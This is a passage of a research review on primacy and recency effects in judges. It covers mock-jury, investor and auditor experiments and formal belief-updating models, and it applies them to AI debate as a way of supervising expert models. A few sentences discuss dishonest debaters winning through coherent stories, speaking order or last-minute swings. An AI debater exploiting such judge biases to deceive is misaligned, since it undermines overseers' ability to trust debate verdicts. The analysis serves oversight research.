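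The second half had more influence than the first. On a scale from 0 to 1, reversing the halves changed the final rating by 0.21 for lay people, 0.14 for court judges, 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for attorneys. The differences between groups were not significant, but with only 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. All three professional groups showed smaller effects than lay people, so the results don't rule out that training reduces the effect.

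Rating the first half of the evidence moved the final rating further toward the side the second half supported, which Wojciechowski and colleagues call the Evaluation Bias. For example, evidence of innocence lowered the final rating of guilt more for people who had already rated the suspect as probably guilty than for people who had only read the first half. If each condition had a similar number of ratings, the reported test statistics imply an order effect of roughly 9 points when people gave one rating and 20 points when they gave two.

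For complex material like this, the belief-adjustment model predicts recency in both conditions, but not that an extra rating will double the effect. One possible explanation for the increase is that some readers update their beliefs as they read, while others wait until the end. Asking for a rating halfway would then make everyone judge step by step.

The size of the effect also varied between cases. It was largest in a case where a man had confessed to possessing amphetamine but a laboratory had found that the substance was a mixture of salt and caffeine. It was smallest in a case where both halves indicated that the suspect had committed the crime and differed only on whether he had an accomplice. This fits the model's prediction that stronger opposing evidence produces more recency.

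Participants read the cases on paper in their own time, so nobody could check that they read the halves in order. Wojciechowski and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 52 psychology students in a classroom with an experimenter present. The recency effect and the Evaluation Bias both appeared again. Three weeks later, the students judged the same cases with the names changed and either the order or the number of ratings switched. This time, only the recency effect appeared. Many students said they remembered the cases, so they probably began the second session with an opinion, whether or not the experimenter asked for a rating halfway.

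### Why the two legal experiments disagree

Wojciechowski and colleagues found a recency effect even though half of their ratings came from people who judged only once per case. Qiao and Lagnado found no significant recency effect unless people rated the last set piece by piece. The table compares both experiments with Trueblood and Busemeyer's mock-jury experiment. The two figures for Wojciechowski and colleagues, and the figure for people who rated whole sets in Study 1, are estimates from the reported test statistics.

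| Experiment | When people gave ratings | Recency in the final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trueblood and Busemeyer | Before the evidence and after each side's case | 9 to 15 points |
| Qiao and Lagnado, Study 1 | After each of eight pieces | 19 points |
| Qiao and Lagnado, Study 1 | After each side's set | About 5 points, not significant |
| Qiao and Lagnado, Study 2 | After each piece of the first set, then after the whole second set | 5 points, not significant |
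| Wojciechowski and colleagues | Once, at the end | About 9 points |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | After each half | About 20 points |

Chance may explain part of the disagreement. Only 78 people rated whole sets in Study 1, each for a single case, while the Polish participants each judged six cases. If the true effect were nine points, an experiment with 78 people would probably not detect it. Qiao and Lagnado's results show that recency was smaller when people rated whole speeches than when they rated every piece, but they don't rule out recency for whole speeches.

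The extra rating at the midpoint should have increased recency among Qiao and Lagnado's participants, which makes the disagreement harder to explain. The questions they answered about the likelihood of the evidence may have offset this. To answer them, participants had to imagine how the same finding could arise if the defendant was guilty and if the defendant was innocent, and Qiao and Lagnado suggest that this may have made the ratings more accurate. The Polish participants answered no such questions, and they read cases chosen because the two halves pointed in opposite directions, which may have strengthened the contrast.

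Wojciechowski and colleagues describe another case in which an early rating may have mattered. Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018) failed to reproduce a recency effect that Bergus and colleagues had reported in 2002. They suggested that this was partly because the original experiment had asked people for an initial judgment, which could have served as an anchor.

### How an early verdict can protect itself

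All of this assumes that a judge who has formed an opinion still reads the next speech fairly. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo (2001) found that mock jurors often do not. According to Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*, 126 college students in their first experiment received background facts, opening arguments and witness affidavits from a mock civil case. As the evidence came in, jurors interpreted it in favour of whichever side they already thought was ahead. Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) reports the same pattern among prospective jurors. Carlson and Russo call this pattern predecisional distortion because it happens before the juror reaches a final decision.

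Distortion helps the first speaker if the opening persuades the judge. In the earlier example of two speeches, each with a strength of 0.3, the second speaker wins because the reply lowers the belief in the first speaker's answer from 0.65 to 0.455. But if the judge discounts the reply's strength by about a quarter, to 0.23, because the first speaker is ahead, the belief ends at 0.50. With any larger discount, the first speaker wins instead. The same judge can therefore show both recency and distortion.

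Something outside the debate can also lead a judge to favour one side. *Understanding pretrial publicity* studied 116 students who acted as jurors in a mock trial. Those who had seen negative publicity about the defendant interpreted testimony more in the prosecution's favour and returned more guilty verdicts. The analysis indicated that this distorted reading of testimony accounted for the publicity's effect on verdicts. A debate judge who arrives with a strong opinion may likewise favour the debater who shares it, whichever side speaks first.

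Frequent judgments can also protect an early opinion. Wojciechowski and colleagues report that Yearsley and Pothos (2016), in *Zeno's Paradox in Decision Making*, found that the more often people had to judge whether a suspect was guilty or innocent, the less likely they were to abandon their initial belief. This effect depends on the number of judgments rather than the order of the evidence, so it isn't primacy in the usual sense. In a debate, though, slower change benefits whoever is ahead when the judge first gives a judgment.

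The quantum model gives a possible explanation. It represents "guilty" and "innocent" as directions at right angles, and a judgment moves the belief onto one of them. New evidence rotates the belief away, and the probability that the judge gives the same answer again is the squared cosine of the angle of rotation. In a simplified example, evidence of innocence that rotates a "guilty" belief by 60 degrees gives a 75% chance of an innocent verdict. If the judge must also decide halfway, after 30 degrees, the judge will probably say "guilty" again, which returns the belief to the "guilty" direction. The chance of a final innocent verdict falls to 37.5%.

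The number of judgments and the amount of evidence between them may reconcile the work of Yearsley and Pothos with the Evaluation Bias, where an extra rating increased the effect of later evidence. In the Polish cases, people gave one extra rating between two large, opposing blocks of evidence. Many judgments between small pieces of evidence could instead reduce the effect of later evidence, because no single piece is strong enough to change the previous answer.

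### Which effect should win

Recency should dominate when the last speech is clear, strong and hard to reinterpret. A laboratory report that the supposed amphetamine is salt and caffeine is hard to distort, even for a judge who has just read a confession. Distortion should dominate when the evidence is ambiguous and the judge already favours one side. For example, a witness who hesitates can seem careful to a judge who believes the witness and evasive to one who doesn't.

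The kind of answer judges must give may also matter. They can record a slight leaning with a number, but choosing between two answers makes them name a leader, which they may then defend. Naming a leader is not enough to produce primacy, though. In Qiao and Lagnado's experiment, participants who rated every piece of evidence also chose guilty or not guilty eight times, and they still showed the strongest recency in the experiment. Answering additional questions about how likely each piece was under guilt and under innocence may have kept them from distorting the evidence, because they had to assess it separately from their verdict.

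The evidence therefore favours predicting recency when a debate has a few long, opposing speeches and the judge gives a numerical rating after each. An early leader has a better chance when the debate has many short, ambiguous messages and the judge picks a winner after each one. These predictions combine findings from separate experiments, none of which varied both the ambiguity of the evidence and the number of judgments.

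### When judges gave ratings in two debate experiments

Two experiments with human judges show why a description like "the judge gave ratings during the debate" is too vague to yield a prediction. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, held debates about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. Each judge assigned a probability to each answer before the debate. The debaters then wrote their opening statements simultaneously. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B took turns in that order until the judge ended the debate.

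The judge gave a new probability once per round. Michael and colleagues showed the judge neither debater's speech until both were ready, so that judges couldn't guess who was lying from how long a speech took to write. The judge rated the debate step by step, but because of this rule each step covered both A's speech and B's reply.

This should make later rounds more influential than earlier ones without automatically favouring B. B gains from recency only if the judge reads A's speech first, silently updates and then reacts to B. The experiments with whole sets and single ratings suggest that this effect could exist but would be smaller than when judges rate every speech. B also had an advantage that didn't depend on recency, because after the opening round B could answer A's latest speech, while A could reply only if the judge allowed another round.

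The rating before the debate should reduce primacy. In 91% of debates, judges started between 45% and 55%, so they had a neutral anchor before reading either side. The debaters also gave their openings simultaneously, so neither spoke first.

Recent arguments could also win because judges chose when to end the debate. Judges lost a few points for each extra round, which encouraged them to stop once they felt sure. In 8% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had just switched answers and stopped before the other side could respond. Michael and colleagues call this a last-minute swing and suggest making judges wait at least one more round after a switch. These swings occurred in only about two of the debates with wrong verdicts, and a judge can switch for good reasons, but recency would cause this kind of mistake. In 25% of the debates with wrong verdicts, the judge stopped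 after a single round, before either side could refute the other. If that round contained only the simultaneous openings, speaking last can't explain those mistakes.

The judges in Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave fewer ratings. They assessed COVID-19 claims that many of them already had opinions about. Before the debate, each judge decided whether the claim was true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, with debater A speaking before debater B and the judge responding after both. The judge gave a second verdict and confidence rating only after the third round.

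This is end-of-sequence judging in that the judges gave only one rating. But they also had to write at least 50 characters of feedback in every round, explaining or criticising what they had read. That probably led many of them to update their opinion each round, as a rating would have. The model would then predict some recency, which would favour B, the last to speak before the verdict. However, the judges wrote their feedback after reading both sides, so like Michael and colleagues' judges, they didn't have to form an opinion between A's speech and B's.

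The initial verdict also makes it unlikely that A gained much from speaking first, because the judges already had an anchor, and often a favourite, before A said anything. Any distortion should have helped whichever debater defended the judge's initial answer. After a debate, only 24% of judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 28% of sceptical judges changed their answer. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 62% of those with low confidence corrected it, compared with 33% of those with high confidence.

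These figures are consistent with distortion but don't prove it, because a Bayesian judge with a confident prior would also need stronger evidence to change sides. The contrast effect is compatible with this pattern, since an attack can lower a confident judge's rating more than an uncertain judge's and still leave the confident judge on the same side. To find out whether B benefited from speaking last, an experimenter would have to compare verdicts by speaking position while balancing which debater defended the judge's initial answer.

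## Short debates and long debates

The ab rule covers a debate in which each side speaks once, but many experiments have three or more rounds. The model handles a longer debate by repeating the same step, so each speech adjusts the belief the judge held after the previous one. The results are calculations from the model, not measurements of real judges.

### What extra rounds do

Suppose that every speech for A has strength *a*, every speech against A has strength *b*, and the judge's sensitivity stays constant. A full round then keeps a fraction q = (1 − a)(1 − b) of the judge's earlier belief in A and adds a fixed amount. By the ab rule, that amount is ab higher when A's debater speaks last in the round. Each further round therefore keeps a fraction q of the existing gap and adds another ab:

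gap after T rounds = ab(1 + q + q² + … + qᵀ⁻¹) = ab(1 − qᵀ)/(1 − q)

With a = b = 0.3, q is 0.49. The gap is 0.09 after one round, 0.134 after two and 0.156 after three, and it levels off at 0.176. If belief starts at even odds, belief in the last speaker's answer reaches 0.578 after three rounds and never passes 0.588.

The prior's weight in the judge's final belief is qᵀ, which is 49% after one round and 12% after three. Extra rounds therefore make the verdict depend less on what the judge thought beforehand and more on who speaks last. Suppose the judge starts at 0.9 in favour of the first speaker's answer and hears equally strong speeches from both sides. A Bayesian judge would stay at 0.9, but the model predicts that belief in the answer will fall to 0.65 after one round, 0.53 after two and 0.47 after three, so the first speaker loses the three-round debate.

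When the belief starts at even odds, though, extra rounds never change the winner. The belief moves from 0.5 towards a fixed limit and stays on the same side of 0.5, so whoever is ahead after the first round is ahead after every later one. The truthful side therefore needs the same strength to win a ten-round debate as a one-round debate. For extra rounds to turn a truthful first speaker's loss into a win, the debate would need something outside this version of the model, such as better arguments in later rounds.

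The gap grows most, in relative terms, when the speeches are weak. With a strength of 0.1 on each side, it rises from 0.01 after one round to a limit of about 0.05. With a strength of 0.6, it rises only from 0.36 to a limit of 0.43, because each new speech removes most of the effect of earlier speeches.

### Alternating turns and blocks

An experimenter could also let one side make all its speeches before the other side begins. Under evaluation, three speeches of strength 0.3 combine into one block of strength 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. The ab rule gives a gap of 0.657 × 0.657, or 0.43, compared with 0.156 when the same six speeches alternate. Starting from even odds, belief in the last speaker's answer ends at 0.72 when the speeches come in blocks and at 0.58 when they alternate.

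Alternation weakens the order effect because the opponent answers every speech except the last. When each side gives all its speeches in a block, no opposing speech follows the last three to reduce their effect. Longer debates widen the difference between the two formats, because the gap approaches 1 with blocks but stays below 0.176 with alternating turns.

In their legal experiments, Trueblood and Busemeyer, Qiao and Lagnado, and Wojciechowski and colleagues all presented one side's evidence in full before the other's. If the model is right about evidence presented in blocks, their results probably overstate the recency effect that the same evidence would produce in an alternating debate.

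A rival model agrees. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, assume that people update almost as Bayes' rule requires but give too little weight to what they already believed:

new log-odds = ω₁ × old log-odds + ω₂ × evidence

When ω₁ is below 1, each new item reduces the influence of all earlier ones. The team's simulations used ω₁ = 0.88. At that value, with three equal speeches per side, the last speaker's advantage in log-odds is about three times as large when each side speaks in one block as when the sides alternate. In the belief-adjustment model, the corresponding ratio is 2.8, measured in probabilities.

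The team tested its model by drawing eight beads, one at a time, from a box that held mostly blue or mostly green beads. After each bead, people rated the probability of each box. The model predicted recency, and stronger recency when the beads of the more common colour were bunched at one end of the series than when they were spread out. Two online studies confirmed this. The beads already drawn stayed on the screen, so forgetting them can't be the whole explanation. A debate judge who can scroll back through the transcript may therefore still show recency.

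Bunching may have another effect that neither formula includes. *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) describes work by Kieren and colleagues, who found that people overreact when a signal breaks a streak, then return roughly to their earlier belief after the next signal. Unlike alternating turns, blocks create streaks of speeches for the same side.

One experiment appears to show primacy instead, but most of the effect comes from differences in starting prices. In *An Examination of Order Effects on Investors' Judgments in an Emerging Market*, El-Gazzar, Saleh and Ibrahim (2018) had 21 postgraduate students in Egypt trade shares in a fictitious company. Seven students received one good and one bad news item before the second trading period and again before the third. Another seven received both good items first, and the last seven received both bad items first. Over the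 whole session, the average price rose by 5.8% with the good news first and fell by 1.7% with the bad news first, which El-Gazzar and colleagues interpret as strong primacy. But prices in the three markets ranged from 119.5 to 126.8 before any news arrived, and only from 124.2 to 126.5 at the end.

### When the judge's sensitivity falls

So far we have assumed that the judge is as sensitive to the sixth speech as to the first. Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction of primacy in long series depends on the judge becoming less sensitive as the series goes on.

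Each turn's share of the final belief shows the effect of a fall most clearly. A speech with a strength of 0.3 supplies 30% of the belief at that moment, and later speeches shrink its share. The table applies this to three alternating rounds that start from even odds, with equally good speeches and a judge whose sensitivity gives the first speech a strength of 0.3.

| | Constant sensitivity | 10% fall per turn | 30% fall per turn |
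|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 12% | 20% | 37% |
| Turn 1 | 5% | 9% | 16% |
| Turn 2 | 7% | 11% | 14% |
| Turn 3 | 10% | 13% | 12% |
| Turn 4 | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| Turn 5 | 21% | 16% | 7% |
| Turn 6 | 30% | 18% | 5% |
| Final belief in the last speaker's answer | 0.578 | 0.527 | 0.469 |

A fall of 10% per turn reduces the last speaker's lead but doesn't remove it. A fall of 30% puts the first speaker ahead, at 0.531, and the judge's prior then supplies more than a third of the final belief instead of an eighth. A judge who tires quickly is therefore harder to move from an initial opinion, and most of the remaining movement favors the first speaker.

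For a debate with one turn each, the point where the advantage changes sides has a simple formula. The opening speech has strength *a*. The reply is just as good, but the judge's sensitivity has fallen to a fraction *r* of what it was, so the reply has strength ra. Starting from 0.5, the opening lowers the belief in the second speaker's answer to (1 − a)/2. The distance from there to 1 is (1 + a)/2, and the reply closes a fraction ra of it. The belief ends at

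(1 − a)/2 + ra(1 + a)/2

This is above 0.5, so the second speaker wins, when r(1 + a) > 1, or equivalently r > 1/(1 + a). For a = 0.3 the threshold is 0.77, so sensitivity has to fall by more than 23% between the two turns before the first speaker benefits. The recency advantage is easier to reverse when speeches are weak. A fall of just over 9% is enough when a = 0.1, while a = 0.6 requires a fall of more than 37%.

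The same threshold applies to any two neighbouring turns in a longer debate, where *a* is the strength of the earlier turn. As strength falls, the threshold rises towards 1, so if strength falls by a fixed percentage each turn, eventually each turn has less influence than the one before. With a 10% fall, influence rises until turn 11 and then declines. The first speaker takes the lead only after about fifteen rounds, because the last speaker's early advantage wears off slowly.

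If sensitivity falls with each turn, debate length alone can therefore change the winner, which cannot happen from even odds when sensitivity is constant. With a fall of 20% per turn, the last speaker is ahead at 0.506 after one round, level after two, and behind at 0.493 after three. A slightly better speech by either side would outweigh these margins.

### Counting turns or counting arguments

Ayuananda and Utami (2017), in *Belief revision towards long-series information*, give the usual limits. A series is short if it has up to 12 items and long if it has at least 17. The rule does not classify series of 13 to 16 items. A six-turn debate is short if each turn counts as one item. If each separate argument counts as an item instead, the debate is still short with two arguments per turn (12 items) but long with three (18 items).

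Under evaluation with constant sensitivity, it makes no difference whether the judge treats each turn or each argument as one item, but if sensitivity falls, this can change which side wins. When sensitivity falls by 10% after every turn, as in the table, the last speaker's answer ends at 0.527 and the last speaker wins. If it falls by 10% after every argument instead, and each speech consists of three equal arguments that together would be worth 0.3 to a fresh judge, that answer ends at 0.478 and the first speaker wins.

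Hogarth and Einhorn worked mostly with short written items whose boundaries were obvious, unlike those between points in a debate speech. One judge may treat a paragraph about a witness as a single point, while another counts the witness's eyesight, motive and earlier lie as three. An experimenter could test whether the number of speeches or the number of arguments matters by keeping six turns and varying how many arguments each speech contains, though longer speeches would also be more complex and might be more persuasive.

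### Forty items

Two sets of experiments used well over 17 items, and they had opposite results. Pinsker (2011) gave people news about a company, with all the good news before all the bad news or the reverse, and asked them to judge its share price. He found recency in every condition of three experiments, two with undergraduates and one with nonprofessional investors, although he had expected a long series to produce primacy. With 40 items, the effect was stronger when people received the items one at a time than all together.

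El-Gazzar and colleagues add that Pinsker found only weak recency with ten good and ten bad items, but strong recency with twenty of each. Falling sensitivity should have made recency weaker in the longer series. The block formula with constant sensitivity predicts the increase. If every item has a strength of 0.05, two blocks of ten give a gap of 0.16 and two blocks of twenty give 0.41. In that example, a fall in sensitivity of about 3% per item would cancel the recency in the longer series. Unless his items were much stronger than 0.05, Pinsker's participants must have lost sensitivity very slowly, if they lost any.

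Pinsker suggests that some investors actively look for information, which can prevent their attention from fading. Questioning the debaters or writing feedback, like saying each item aloud, may keep a judge attentive. The model therefore gives less reason to expect primacy in long debates when judges do this than when they only read.

Ayuananda and Utami, by contrast, conclude that a long series of items produced primacy. They asked 116 accounting students in Indonesia to act as senior auditors and assess a manufacturer's internal controls, and analysed the answers of the 111 who passed a comprehension check. The students received 20 favourable and 20 unfavourable items, either one at a time or all together, and as text or as video. The items included a favourable one that employees had to wear identity cards to enter the site and an unfavourable one that finished goods went into the warehouse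 uninspected.

Their own averages don't support this conclusion. They infer primacy from higher scores when students received items one at a time than when they received them together, and from higher scores for video than for text. Neither comparison shows whether early items counted for more than late ones. To find that out, one has to compare the two orders:

| How students received the 40 items | Favourable items first | Favourable items last |
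|---|---|---|
| One at a time, text | 95.75 | 136.38 |
| One at a time, video | 182.29 | 181.14 |
| One at a time, both formats | 142.35 | 159.59 |
| All together, both formats | 79.69 | 77.72 |

Students who read the items one at a time gave much better scores when the favourable items came last, a recency effect. Order made almost no difference for students who watched the items on video or for those who received everything together. The difference in the text groups is large compared with the spread of their scores, but the difference for text and video combined could be due to chance. Ayuananda and Utami also don't explain the scale, and scores for items given one at a time are about twice as high as the others, so the two procedures may not have measured the same thing.

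On this reading, the two sets of experiments largely stop conflicting. Neither gives good evidence for primacy with 40 items, and both show some form of recency when people read the items one at a time. Recency would favor the second speaker in a long debate, but both sets used blocks, where the model predicts the largest recency effect.

A later experiment did find some primacy. *The impact of order effects on nonprofessional investors' belief revision* (Daigle, Pinsker and Pitre, 2015) presented a long series of company news to participants trading in an experimental market. According to El-Gazzar and colleagues, early news had more influence at first, but this primacy turned into recency over time. A gradual loss of sensitivity would produce the opposite pattern. If debate judges behaved in the same way, the advantage would shift from the first speaker to the second as the debate continued.

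### Does attention fade?

Sarnoff tested updating over only four signals, but her results bear on the assumptions behind the longer calculations. Participants guessed which of two states was true and gave a probability after each signal. Between a quarter and a third of them showed order effects. When the last of four signals conflicted with the other three, their beliefs were 25 to 57 percentage points lower than when the conflicting signal came earlier. The majority showed almost no order effects. An average gap of 15 points between speaking orders could therefore arise because one judge in three shifts by 45 points and the others barely shift, so the typical judge that the formula describes may not exist.

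Sarnoff also found that beliefs became more extreme as signals accumulated, even when the additional signals cancelled out. Two signals in favour and one against carry the same information as one in favour, but for the same net evidence, participants' beliefs were 4 to 10 points higher in the second half of a series than in the first, after allowing for differences in their current belief. The belief-adjustment model does not account for this, because it assumes that earlier signals affect a judge's response only through the current belief. In a debate, a judge at 0.6 after five speeches may react differently to the next speech from a judge at 0.6 after one.

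People can also keep taking in evidence over a series that counts as long. In *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, Rottman and Zhang (2025) showed 186 people a series of 24 events. In each event, the participant either took a medicine or didn't, and then either had a side effect or didn't. The medicine had a strong effect in one half of the series and none in the other. Participants were able to notice the change, so they can't have ignored the second half. Rottman and Zhang also cite research in which extra load on working memory, which holds information for a short time, shifted causal judgments towards recency. A long debate both loads the judge's memory and tires the judge, and these may shift judgments in opposite directions.

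Primacy can arise without any loss of attention. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* describes models in which a person adds up evidence until the total reaches a boundary, then commits to an answer and ignores the rest. A longer debate gives such a judge more chances to commit before the end, and a strong opening makes an early commitment more likely. But if the exchanges are close, the total might never reach the boundary, even in a long debate. Primacy in this judge therefore depends on how lopsided the early evidence is, rather than on the amount of evidence, as it would in a tired judge.

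Length can have the opposite effect to the one Hogarth and Einhorn predicted. Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, simulated people who meet options one by one and compare each with their current favourite. Early options gained a sizeable advantage only when the sequence was fairly short or people were very reluctant to give up a favourite. Choosing among many options differs from weighing arguments about two answers, so this result shows only that judging things in sequence doesn't always produce primacy when the series is long.

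Language models don't get tired, but their sensitivity could still depend on where an item appears in the text. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models how likely a biological hypothesis was, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. They then added results from related experiments one at a time and asked for a new probability after each. In one test they placed the same result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a series of ten. Four models reacted to it most when it came first, as we would expect if sensitivity falls over the series. Two others, Claude Opus 5 and a version of the team's own Ibis0 that reasons before answering, reacted less when it came first. GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear pattern.

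Ibis0 is a further-trained version of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the team also tested in two modes. Several of the models are therefore related, and the count of four is weaker evidence than it would be if they were not. The results still show that no single prediction holds for all language-model judges. Given the same ten arguments, one judge may favour the debater who speaks first and another the debater who speaks last.

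## Simple arguments and complex arguments

In the belief-adjustment model, complexity depends on how much information each item of evidence contains, how unfamiliar the material is, and how much effort it takes to combine the items into one opinion. According to Qiao and Lagnado, Hogarth and Einhorn count a task as simple when each piece of evidence is a single item and the task is likely to be familiar. A task is complex when it involves a lot of information, unfamiliar material, or both.

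Complexity therefore depends on the judge as well as the text. "The patch fixes the overflow but leaves the race condition" is easy for a programmer to understand but hard for most other people. Judges in AI debates usually know less than the debaters, so they may find even short speeches complex.

Complexity matters most when the judge gives only one verdict. Complex arguments should then produce recency instead of primacy, because judges who can't keep everything in mind update as they read.

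### The same debate in lines and in pages

Suppose two debaters argue about whether a bridge is safe to reopen. The debater for "safe" opens, each side speaks twice, and the judge gives one verdict at the end. In the simple version, each turn is one line, such as "Inspectors found no cracks in the deck." In the complex version, each turn is a page about load calculations, metal fatigue and sensor errors. To isolate the effect of complexity, assume the speeches are equally persuasive in both versions. Taken alone, each speech for "safe" suggests a belief of 0.8 that the bridge is safe, and each speech against suggests 0.2.

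The judge of the one-line debate takes the opening speech, 0.8, as the anchor. The other three turns average 0.4. With an adjustment weight of 0.5, the final belief is 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.8) = 0.60, and the first speaker wins.

The judge of the page-long debate starts with a belief of 0.5 and updates it silently after each speech. If each new speech gets 30% of the weight, the belief moves to 0.59, 0.47, 0.57 and finally 0.46, so the second speaker wins. A word limit that makes speeches easy to follow could therefore shift the advantage from the second speaker to the first.

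Longer speeches also tend to contain more arguments, which would push the verdict back towards primacy if the judge's sensitivity falls with each argument. The model doesn't predict which effect is larger.

### Evidence that complexity changes the order effect

Adelman, Tolcott and Bresnick (1993), in *Examining the Effect of Information Order on Expert Judgment*, gave air defence personnel a short, simple task and found that the effect of order depended on how participants had to respond, as the model predicts. This result alone doesn't establish primacy in single verdicts, because a recency effect that only weakened when people answered once would also produce it.

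For complex material, the best support comes from *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017). Participants acted as jurors in the case of an employee accused of stealing from the company safe. Few people knew the access code, a confident eyewitness had identified the employee, and a car of the same uncommon type as his had been at the scene. The strongest evidence in his favour was that someone had seen him shortly afterwards in a place hard to reach in that time. Participants saw each item once, on a screen, and couldn't go back.

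In the second of two studies, with 332 people, those who gave only a final judgment put the probability of guilt at about 54% when the incriminating evidence came first and 69% when it came last. This 15-point difference is a recency effect, which the model predicts for complex material when people make a single judgment. A third group, which read incriminating and exonerating items in a mixed order, averaged about 65%. The first study, with 221 people, compared only the incriminating-first order with the mixed order and found a gap of about 12 points.

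Midway through, Engel and colleagues also asked about half of the participants which verdict they leaned towards. If people already update while they read complex material, this question should have little influence on the order effect, and it didn't change it significantly. In the Polish experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues, however, asking for a rating at the midpoint roughly doubled the effect. That experiment asked for a number rather than a provisional choice, but it is unclear why a number should have more influence.

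The recency effect could also reduce accuracy. By Bayes' rule, the probability of guilt in this case was above 99.9%, so the people who read the exonerating evidence last ended furthest from the right answer. In a debate on the same evidence, the truthful side would have done worse if it had spoken first.

Some complex cases show primacy instead. D. C. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, found it after varying the order of witnesses and testimony within the structure of a criminal trial. A simulated trial with several witnesses seems complex enough for the model to predict recency, so this result counts against the model.

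Engel and colleagues describe an experiment by Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) that is less clear. Among mock jurors who gave a judgment only at the end, only those who had received background information showed recency. This information may have made the task complex enough for people to update as they read. But it may also have given them an anchor before the first witness, which would reduce primacy for a different reason.

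*Order effects in contingency learning* (2006) suggests another way complexity could weaken primacy. The paper studies how people learn whether one event tends to accompany another. They form a hypothesis from early evidence and don't adjust it enough when later evidence arrives. Learning many relationships at once makes it harder to form that first hypothesis. By this account, a complex debate would take away the first speaker's advantage without necessarily giving one to the second.

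Qiao and Lagnado found no significant order effect when people rated whole sets of evidence, which is compatible with that account. Their task meets Hogarth and Einhorn's definition of complex, but Qiao and Lagnado suggest it may not have been complex enough to make people update step by step. They may be right, but without a threshold for complexity, researchers can explain any missing recency effect this way. Experimenters could avoid this problem by measuring complexity beforehand, for example by testing how much of the early speeches a separate group remembers after reading the whole debate.

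### Whitesmith's meta-analysis

Whitesmith (2022) argues that the results of a meta-analysis of research on primacy and recency undermine key assumptions of the belief-adjustment model. The meta-analysis, in the chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects* of *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, found no compelling evidence that these effects differ between intelligence analysis and other tasks. The volume and type of information, reliance on recall and accountability are likely to influence the effects.

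The amount of material and the reliance on recall both contribute to what Hogarth and Einhorn call complexity, but they can vary separately. A judge with a long transcript doesn't have to remember it all, while a judge who listens to a short spoken debate has to rely on memory. If amount and recall affect judgments differently, classifying both debates as "complex" would hide the difference.

Accountability means that people expect to justify their judgment to someone else. The model has no term for it, so two judges with the same anchor and the same sensitivity should respond identically to a speech even if only one must defend the verdict. To include accountability in the model, an experimenter would have to assume that it changes the judge's sensitivity or how the judge combines the speeches. Debate experiments that require written reasons may therefore produce different order effects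 from those that require only a choice.

### The story model

In Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, jurors use the evidence and their own knowledge to construct an account of what happened, then choose the verdict that fits it best. Pennington and Hastie doubt that jurors keep a running total at all. *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* explains why a trial encourages jurors to construct stories. The evidence can take days to present, describes events out of order and leaves gaps, and the meaning of one statement often depends on others. A debate with long technical speeches shares many of these features.

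Jurors usually accept the story that seems most complete, consistent and plausible. If more than one story seems coherent, they are less certain. Hastie and Pennington warn that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources and to the strength of the inferences from evidence to conclusion. A dishonest debater with a coherent story could therefore beat an honest one whose account is better supported but incomplete.

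The story model allows two predictions about speaking order. Qiao and Lagnado reason that if judges care about coherence rather than sequence, it should matter little which side goes first. The other prediction is that judges might favor the first usable story they hear. Hastie (2008), in *What's the story?*, reports that previewing a story in an opening statement makes a matching verdict more likely. With alternating turns, the first speaker can preview a story before the judge has heard any other.

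Hastie describes two experiments that support the model. In one, mock jurors took a memory test after reading the evidence. They were more likely to say a sentence had been part of the trial if it belonged to the story behind their own verdict. In the other, Pennington and Hastie varied the order of evidence within each side's case. Mock jurors convicted most often when the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's followed the order of the original witnesses. They convicted least often when the two sides swapped orders.

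The second experiment is a problem for the adding form of the belief-adjustment model, in which arguments for the same side have the same total effect in any order. The story model instead predicts that debaters can gain by presenting events chronologically, whether they speak first or last.

However, constructing a coherent account doesn't protect people from recency. Before reading about the theft, Engel and colleagues' participants judged similar evidence in unrelated everyday situations, such as an eyewitness's identification of someone who had brought flowers for a colleague. When they rated the evidence again after their verdict, their ratings had moved towards that verdict by an average of 4% to 5% of the scale. People had adjusted their view of the evidence to fit their verdict, but the order of the evidence still affected the verdict.

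Hastie and Pennington don't claim that everyone constructs stories. They based the story model mainly on criminal trials and had not studied especially violent or politically charged cases. They also suggest that a formula might describe the overall pattern of judgments while the story model explains how people reach them. The two accounts therefore conflict only where they predict different verdicts.

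### How to tell the two accounts apart

The most direct test would vary both complexity and speaking order and ask judges for one verdict at the end. The belief-adjustment model predicts that the advantage will shift from the first speaker to the second as the arguments become more complex. If judges of complex debates build stories, speaking order should make little difference or favour the first complete story.

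In the adding form of the belief-adjustment model, a weak argument can never hurt the side it supports. But Hastie reports that in a study by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), mock jurors who had read a weak prosecution story returned more guilty verdicts when a weak defence story followed than when there was no defence story. In Trueblood and Busemeyer's experiment, however, a weak defence lowered the average rating of guilt after a weak prosecution, perhaps because rating guilt after each side's case encouraged jurors to adjust a number rather than compare stories.

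An experimenter could test debates with one-line arguments and debates with page-long arguments, following the same opening speech at each length with either a weak reply or no reply. If weak replies helped the replying side in the short debates but hurt it in the long ones, that would suggest that judges add up simple arguments but compare stories when the arguments are complex.

Whether the judge can explain away the last speech may matter too. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air*, Adelman describes simulator research in which experienced air defence officers interpreted the same information differently when it arrived in a different order. They showed primacy when they could explain away the latest information and recency when they couldn't.

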